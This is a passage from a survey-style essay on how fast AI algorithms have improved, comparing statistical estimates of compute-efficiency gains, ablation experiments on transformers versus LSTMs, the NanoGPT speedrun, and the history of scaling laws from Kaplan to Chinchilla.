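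The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and q measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k). Estimating k required models that differed in compute but not in method, and only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, provided enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

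That estimate is sensitive to errors in k, because k appears in the exponent. The separate Llama generations gave 5×, 4× and 20× a year, and the full range was 1× to 50×. Estimating k from all models together gave only 2.7× to 3.5×. This probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate of k includes some of the methods' effect. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×. Tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score gave a median of 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

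Prices can be used to estimate algorithmic progress even when developers keep the details of training secret. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year for frontier models. Part of that drop came from competition between sellers and part from cheaper hardware. To remove these effects, they looked only at open models, which anyone can download and run, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. The remaining drop was about 3× a year. This agrees with the 2024 estimate but doesn't quite confirm it, because it is a rate for running models, not training them. The two rates can differ, for example if developers train small models for longer than usual to make them cheaper to run.

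The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher drew a line through the most compute-efficient models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by about 60 on a weighted average of the lines, with weights that he chose by judgement.

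Scher calls this "catch-up" progress because it measures how quickly someone can match a level that another developer has already reached. Followers know that the level is attainable and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, so a rate of 60× for them is compatible with a much lower rate for the leading companies. The rate matters more for how quickly abilities spread than for how quickly the best models improve. The lines also vary widely, and one implies about 30,000× a year, so the median is the safer figure. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

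### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 formula assumes that in any given year every developer has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong if that is false. Let ε stand for how far a developer's methods are ahead of the average for their year. If we keep only the data term of the formula and take logarithms, the true relation becomes:

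ln L = ln B − β × ln D − b·t − β × ε

Analysts can observe the loss, the amount of data and the date, but not ε. If developers with better methods also tend to use more data, the fitted β will include some of the effect of those methods and be too high. The estimated rate of progress, b / β, will then be too low. If developers with better methods use less data, β will be too low and the rate too high. Whitfill plausibly suggests that they might use less, because a company that already leads with a modest dataset has little incentive to pay for a huge one.

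In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.04. Using the experimental value makes estimated progress nine times slower, with effective data doubling in about seven years instead of nine months, or growing 10% a year. Whitfill presents this only as a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and attributed it to the size of their models, most of which lie in a range where different exponents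 are hard to distinguish. Both explanations could be partly right, and the dataset can't be used to separate them.

Whitfill's objection applies to almost any estimate based on published models, because companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Researchers could avoid the problem by assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments. They could also look for something that changed companies' compute without changing the quality of their methods.

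### Better data and the missing later stages

The 2024 study covers only pre-training. Newer studies include some gains from post-training because they use benchmark scores of finished models. However, developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to estimate a trend, and leaving out that compute makes a model look more efficient than it was. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a measure based on training does not count.

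Better data may account for much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, argues this in a February 2026 reassessment for Epoch AI. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, compute efficiency should have improved about a million-fold in that time, but Ho doesn't think their designs differ nearly enough to explain such a large gain. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web text to carefully filtered text and synthetic data (text written by other models), and the leading companies began spending billions of dollars on data.

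Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how big such savings can be. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT model with 3% of its training compute, although the 3% excludes the compute Google used to train BERT. Ho is not sure that better data explains the whole gap, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

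Whether this counts as algorithmic progress is partly a matter of definition, but the source of the gains matters for prediction. Developers pay for data, and they can't distill a model until someone has trained a larger one. To that extent, "algorithmic" progress depends on spending and compute, and would probably slow if their growth slowed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a related concern. In its experiments, most of the gains came from a few changes that save more compute at larger scale, so the time term would partly measure the effect of growing compute.

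### Where the estimates stand in 2026

Ho's best guess in the reassessment was that compute requirements fall by about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He based this on judgement rather than a new calculation and warned that it might change from day to day. He considered the evidence poor but thought it unlikely that several methods would all point to fast progress by coincidence. He also reported a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64× a year, based on updated data. Whitfill had found an error in the study's code, but correcting it changed the results little.

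*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) gives a lower figure than Ho's, 2.5× a year (0.92 in natural logarithms). Tadepalli averaged four estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices in *The Price of Progress*. His figure is lower partly because he wanted to estimate how fast running a model on a fixed task gets cheaper, and partly because the other three estimates mostly describe the years before reasoning models.

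| Source | Data | Fall in compute or price per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet models from 2012 on | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%), later 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | language models from 2023 on | 6× | 1–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | prices for running open models | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
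| Scher | most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2–200× (80%), around a forecast of 20× |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | judgement from earlier studies | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | four earlier estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The figures in the first two rows are converted from halving times. The interval for Gundlach and colleagues comes from Tadepalli, who reports their result on one benchmark of science questions.

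Official documents have been slower to reflect the doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still puts algorithmic progress at 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. That range is far narrower than the one Ho now considers reasonable.

### The constant rate is an assumption

Both fitted formulas, for images and for text, contain a time term, e^(−b·t), in which the rate b is constant over the whole period. The researchers chose this exponential form in advance and used the data to estimate b, so the fits cannot show that progress was exponential.

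Suppose that algorithms did not improve for five years, then became 1,000 times more efficient in a single day, and then did not improve for another five years. If the models in the dataset are spread evenly over the ten years, the best-fit straight line through the logarithm of efficiency rises by 4.5 orders of magnitude over that period. That is 2.8× a year, or a halving time of eight months. A single jump would therefore produce almost the same headline estimate as the 2024 study.

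The step would be obvious in clean data, but real models differ so much in size, data and method that it could easily be hidden. The preferred formula of Ho and colleagues explained about 91% of the variation in held-out models, but its size and data terms could account for most of that, so the good fit doesn't show whether there was a step. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that newer methods would gain more from each increase in scale. Those versions fitted nearly as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation. The fits are too similar to distinguish a steady gain in efficiency from a change in how well models scale.

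Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their result as evidence of a constant pace. They would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for each year, but they had too few models, and most were from the later years.

Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up by splitting their data at the start of a chosen year and estimating a halving time for each side, using cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was large only for 2017 and usually small for the other years. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up but warned that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes. When they fitted only the non-transformer models, about half the data, the interval for the halving time ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is compatible with both fast progress and decline.

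They found one large step, the transformer, which they estimate reduced compute requirements by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46). That gain equals nearly two years of average progress from a single design, so the exponential curve is at best an average over steps of very different sizes. The gain is still well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

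A better test would estimate efficiency separately for each period, using the same measure and enough models in each to detect a change. Another would fit the formula only to models released before some date, then check its predictions for later ones. Either test could produce evidence against steady progress, which a single fit to the whole period can't do.

The closest available comparison suggests that algorithmic progress may have sped up. To check their formula, Ho and colleagues tracked the minimum compute needed to match three language models, mostly between 2019 and 2023. It halved every 5.9, 6.9 and 14.9 months, which equals efficiency gains of between 1.7× and 4.1× a year. Scher's similar method gave 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025. Part of the difference must come from the measures, because the earlier comparison used loss on plain text and the later one used benchmarks that reward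 post-training. But if even a modest part of it is real, algorithmic progress sped up just as reasoning models arrived, and a forecaster who relied on the 2024 rate would have underestimated it.

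## Experiments that run old and new methods side by side

Statistical estimates depend on which models developers chose to build and describe. An experimenter can instead train an old method and a new one on the same data and compare their performance. Few people have done this, and nearly always with small models, but their results change what estimates of fast algorithmic progress seem to mean.

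### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes, one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt it in 2022. He kept its design, its 9,760 parameters and the size of its training set, 7,291 greyscale images. The original images seem to have disappeared, so he used similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

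Karpathy then added methods from the following three decades. A modern loss function slightly increased the errors at first, to 87, and a newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, reduced them to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, which gives the network more varied examples, cut the count to 43. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from just memorising its examples. Together with a simpler type of unit, it brought the count down to 32, about 60% fewer errors than the copy made. Training on seven times as much data gave 54 errors with the old methods and 24 with the new ones.

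The improved network needed almost four times as much training, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation, so it made fewer errors but did not save compute. Karpathy also soon ran out of changes that helped. A miniature transformer for images did worse than the old design, and several well-known inventions of the 2010s only help in much larger networks. Reducing errors further would have taken a bigger network and therefore a more powerful computer. Researchers in 1989 could have used some of the later ideas, but without more computing power they would have missed much of the value of the others.

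### Reaching AlexNet's accuracy again

The 44-fold reduction in training compute that Hernandez and Brown reported in 2020 also came from retraining old and new networks. They took public versions of image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy and counted the operations. The reduction came in five steps. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, and four later designs each lowered the record further, by factors of about 2.6, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.8.

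Most researchers found these gains surprisingly large and regular, but the total depends on details of training. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the weights change, which often raised a newer model's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

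Their method leaves out the kind of advance most likely to be a jump. It measures progress only after someone has reached a given accuracy, so it does not count AlexNet's own advance, although no earlier system could match AlexNet's accuracy. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same work, argues that new capabilities generally represent more progress than later reductions in the compute needed to reach them.

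Compute requirements fell further and faster in translation, where a new design replaced the old one. The transformer beat a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, and Google's GNMT, which was only a year older than the transformer, with 9 times less. Both earlier systems were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running memory.

### Taking improvements out again

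*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is the most thorough attempt to do this for language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT released it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wanted to know which inventions could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a working system to see how much worse it gets. Starting from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving (1.87×) came from placing normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers, before each layer instead of after it. A modern optimiser saved 1.67×, a newer way of encoding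 word positions 1.44×, and a newer type of unit 1.17×. Changing the schedule for the weight adjustments made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains were also smaller in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts that the modern model should need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For the changes made to the transformer since 2017, the prediction was 3.55× and the result 1.33×. This is probably because developers choose components that work well together, so putting one old part into a modern model does more damage than going back to a complete set of old parts. The size of the shortfall depends on the method of measurement. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 5.9× and 2.7×. With either method, combining the savings reported in separate papers will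 overstate the total.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. These included about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, up to 3× for better datasets, and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these estimates, the total came to about 76×, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

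### One idea whose value grows with compute

The transformer's 7.9× gain over the LSTM applies at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach's group trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the gap widened as the models improved, reaching 29× at a loss of 4.4. Most of the missing progress could therefore come from one invention, the transformer, which saves more compute as developers train larger models.

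The reason is a difference in slope. Suppose an old method's loss falls with training compute C as A·C^(−a), and a new method's as B·C^(−b), with b greater than a. (Both formulas leave out the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, which the researchers put at 1.9.) To find the compute-equivalent gain, let the old method use C and the new one K, and set their losses equal:

A·C^(−a) = B·K^(−b)

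K = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

gain = C / K = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent 1 − a/b is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is greater than a, the gain grows with compute. C is the old method's compute, but after switching, developers use K, and in terms of K the gain is (A/B)^(1/a) × K^(b/a − 1).

The LSTM fit has A = 39.7 and a = 0.067, and the modern transformer has B = 86.2 and b = 0.093. The gain therefore grows as C^0.28, or as K^0.39:

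| Compute used for the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need for the same loss (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15× |
| 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 | 91× |
| 10^20 | 5 × 10^22 | 540× |
| 10^22 | 3 × 10^25 | 3,200× |

Suppose researchers adopted the transformer and never had another idea, while training compute kept growing by 4.1× a year, as it has for notable models. The transformer's gain over the LSTM would still rise by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or about 1.7, every year. An analyst who compared each year's models with the LSTM would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart and report steady algorithmic progress, although there had been only one new idea. The saving would be real, since an LSTM would need that much more compute to match the transformer if the fits hold. But it would grow only because training compute kept growing.

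*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the fits to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimates a total gain of 3,360× since 2012. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes 352×, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text contributes another 3.7×. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes 2.6×. For small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, the methods of that decade may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have given.

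The choice of reference method can even determine whether there seems to be any progress. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant 2× gain, so the yearly improvement is zero.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT study to separate the two effects. The gain was 21,400× with the historical growth in compute, but 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads the smaller gain over 2017 to 2025, for a doubling every 13 months, while Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023, for 1.58× a year or a doubling about every 18 months. Most of the 155× again came from the single move to the transformer, so a smooth yearly rate describes it poorly.

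### How far the small experiments reach

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, whose 2024 estimate prompted the experiments, finds the study's main point plausible. His main objection is that the study extrapolates far beyond its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the study extends the lines by about five orders of magnitude, a range over which the difference in slope might change.

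Small errors in the slopes also make a large difference at that distance. When Gundlach's group changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The estimated total has also changed between versions of the study; the conference abstract gives 6,930× for the same period. The share due to the two large changes is a safer finding than the total, because it hardly moved between versions, from close to 90% to 88%, and remained a majority in the sensitivity tests.

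The LSTM might be a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and the experimenters acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The translation results from 2020 provide a check because they compare full-sized systems built to perform as well as possible. They gave savings of 61× and 9×, depending on the LSTM system used for comparison. At 2017 compute levels, the MIT fits give about 77×. The experimental results are therefore plausible for a weaker LSTM system, but they may overstate the transformer's improvement over the best one.

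A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, complained that the study had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. The reader's list came mostly from recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Gundlach replied that the study was meant to explain gains up to 2023, so those innovations fell outside its scope. That is a fair answer, but it means the 88% figure is weak evidence about the period since. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence can't easily explain that, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

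Another reader doubted that scale dependence had distorted the 2024 estimate. After 2018, Ho's data include models of many sizes from each period, so if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the statistical fit should have shown no progress. The objection is sound in principle, but compute and date rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. The fit's formula also assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale.

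Newer evidence suggests that the MIT study may have understated the effect of scale. That study treats mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× saving. Forethought cites two other studies, one estimating a saving of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but both studies imply that a second major invention, like the transformer, saves more as compute grows.

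### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the training data, which the MIT experiments had held fixed. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations from scratch with budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. To compare models trained on different text, they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their earliest recipe was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so the comparison excludes the switch to transformers, the largest change in the MIT study.

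Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and from models are mostly independent, but their compute figures fit this less well. Using both improvements together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, while multiplying the separate gains gives 44×. In the ablations, too, the combined gain was much smaller than the separate gains would imply. The yearly rate is also well below the roughly 3× in Ho's 2024 estimate, although Patel and Han warn that some improvements only help in larger models or with longer texts.

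Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued for the importance of data, but by August 2025 he saw signs that methods were starting to contribute more, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models and new designs from DeepSeek and Google. Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. GPT-2's training repeated a small dataset many times, and he suspects that much of the later improvement came simply from training on more text with fewer repeats. He puts the gain from quality alone at 2× to 4× over the period.

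It is also unclear how much better data would help the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits when useless text is carefully filtered out. A large model can absorb almost any text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm once compute was high enough. The gains from better data may therefore shrink with scale, unlike those from the transformer.

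Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning method have probably made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, about 600 times the $73 for nanochat. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6× of this, better learning methods for 5×, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5× and better data for 8×. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the breakdown is a consistency check and not a measurement. He also wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience of training language models.

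He also disputes a much higher figure from inside the industry. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year. That rate would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, and Byrnes suspects some double-counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, they may spend more time waiting for one another until its engineers restore the old efficiency. An insider might count that fix as algorithmic progress, while outsiders count the same gain as growth in compute. Amodei may also have meant that the rate was lower in earlier years, which would make his claim less extreme.

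### Speed contests

Since May 2024, programmers have competed in the NanoGPT speedrun to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest fixes the training text, the target loss (3.28), the hardware (eight Nvidia H100 chips) and the approximate size of the model (124 million parameters). Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see what changed.

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR used an AI tool to help sort the records by how deep the new idea was. Fairly simple changes, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new software library, made training 21 times faster, which leaves a further factor of about 1.5 for everything METR rated as deep or a breakthrough. METR also sorted the ideas by origin. Those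 imported from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones 3.0-fold and original ones 1.6-fold.

The individual steps are small. In the early records listed by *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the largest improvement cut training time from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, and it combined several changes. The record that introduced Muon, an optimiser later adopted by developers of much larger models, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26 that would hardly stand out on a chart.

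The records also fell at an uneven pace. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants reached 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that time until July, and then cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. Much of the early gain came from adding improvements that other researchers had already published but the starting program lacked. Averaged over the contest's 22 months, the whole gain is about 6.5× a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 instead and gets about 1.6× a year, which is the better guide to the pace of invention.

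Gundlach also found that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while running them more efficiently gave a speedup of only about 1.1×. The gains were similar in a parallel contest for a model nearly three times as large, so none of the winning ideas seems to grow in value with scale as the transformer did. The contest was unlikely to reveal such an idea, because it keeps the model small and rewards whatever works at that size. Its records also leave out failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how much searching each small step took.

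The MIT experiments imply a gain of only 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, while the contest's average rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's tricks work only at its scale, but he also thinks his group probably missed some innovations, so small steps may add up to more than the ablations suggest.

### Small steps and large ones

Almost all algorithmic inventions have been small steps, but one change, from the LSTM to the transformer, has probably saved more compute in large models since 2012 than all the others put together. The small steps since GPT-2 seem to have improved efficiency by between 1.2× and 1.6× a year at the scales people have tested. They are frequent enough to form a fairly steady trend, but a much slower one than the headline estimates. Getting to 3× a year or more requires adding better data, later stages of training or the transformer's growing advantage,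 all of which depend partly on how much developers spend.

This gives the claim of steady progress some support, but algorithmic progress may have looked smooth largely because compute grew smoothly. Once the transformer existed, someone who trained it and an LSTM at several sizes could have measured the two slopes and predicted that the gap would widen. Before then, nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend that the transformer was coming, or when. The next such invention may also be hard to recognise, because a method with a steeper slope can look no better than the current one, or even worse, in the small experiments where researchers first try it.

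## Experiments on predicting error from compute

Comparing the slopes of two methods makes sense only if a model's loss falls along a regular curve as compute grows. Researchers test this with scaling experiments, in which they train a series of small models by one recipe, fit a curve to the losses, and predict the loss of a much larger model. They then train that model to measure the error in their prediction. If they publish the forecast before the result, this is a stricter test of predictability than a historical record, because nobody can adjust the curve to fit the result.

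Only a few small models are needed. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* recommends starting with about five models of different sizes and discarding losses from the first 10 billion tokens of training because they are too noisy to help.

### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In the early 1990s Shun-ichi Amari, Sebastian Seung and others used methods from statistical physics to work out how a network's error should fall as it learns from more examples. Amari's theory gave power laws, in which the error is proportional to m^(−0.5), m^(−1) or m^(−2) for m examples, depending on the problem. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) compared such predictions with real networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. The networks' errors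 followed power laws in all four fields, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At the exponent measured for translation, −0.128, halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, compared with four times as much at an exponent of −0.5. The theorists were right to expect a power law, but researchers still have to measure its exponent.

Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured different slopes for LSTMs and transformers, which suggests that a better design can sometimes make the curve steeper.

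*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With a well-chosen model size, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed later studies and found that nearly all that fit this kind of formula get an exponent of about 0.05. The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that the loss approaches zero as compute grows, and nobody can predict every next word with certainty.

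Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

In this formula, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Ho and colleagues later added their time term to it, and these symbols mean the same in their version. A / N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

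For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, they give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 + 410.7 / (3 × 10^11)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99

The shortage of text adds nearly five times as much loss as the limited size, so the developers could have done better with a smaller model and more text. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens costs about as much to train. The formula gives it a lower loss:

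L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Hoffmann's team trained that model and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

### A precise law that misled its users

Many developers had built models like Gopher because they followed Kaplan's advice on how to divide a compute budget. Kaplan's group had concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. A budget 10,000 times larger would then call for a model about 830 times larger and 12 times as much text. Developers went on to train models with 175 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters, all on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group later found that model size and text should both grow at about C^0.5, or 100-fold each for the same increase in budget.

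Hoffmann's group suspected that Kaplan's had mishandled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually, and Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and others with more than 900 training runs. They recreated Kaplan's conditions and then corrected them one at a time:

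| Conditions | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute used by the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size instead | 0.497 |

The first exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan's group originally measured 0.88 and then adjusted it to 0.73. Lowering the learning rate on a better schedule, which Hoffmann's group had thought essential, made little difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) offers a partly different explanation. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. Pearce and Song also left them out,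 using data simulated from Hoffmann's formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

No one could have detected the error in Kaplan's law from how well it fit the data. In the recreation by Porian and colleagues, the mistaken law explained 99.9% of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than the corrected law did. Its 95% interval, 0.82 to 0.85, was narrow and far from the right answer. Such an interval accounts for random noise but not for a flaw in the set-up that affects small models more than large ones. Kaplan's law correctly predicted that larger runs would reach a lower loss, but it led developers to allocate compute badly, which is why correcting it gave a 3.7-fold saving in compute.

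Hoffmann's constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting software had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's group later confirmed, and rounding β had made the published formula even less accurate. The refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

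Refitting changes the predicted loss for Chinchilla itself only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97. For a model ten times larger with ten times as much text, the published constants give 1.81 and the refitted ones 1.89. The two fits use largely the same experiments, but 1.81 is just below the refitted floor, so no model could reach it if the refitted constants are right. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, which is too large to tell whether a model could reach 1.81.

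### Forecasts made before the result

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI's researchers predicted its final loss on a collection of the company's own code that they had kept out of the training data. They fitted a curve to the results of models trained with at most a 10,000th of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from GPT-4's own run. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate and shows it on a chart, but gives no figure for the error.

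Two later tests do report their forecast errors. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered its forecast for Delphi, a series of models trained by a single recipe. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10^23 FLOP. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast for this model, made with 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the actual loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied the method to transformers trained on data from particle physics. It fitted a curve, then tested it on five more models, trained afterwards with up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%.

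| Forecast | Compute of the largest run relative to the fitted runs | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | at least 10,000× | not published |
| Largest Delphi model | 300× | within 0.2% |
| Particle-physics models | up to 113× | at most 0.66% |

Small errors in predicted loss correspond to large differences in compute, because the loss changes slowly with compute. With the refitted constants, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 1% would take about twice the compute, so a 1% error in a forecast corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 15% of the compute. If Delphi's curve is similarly steep, its forecast was still very good for a 300-fold extrapolation.

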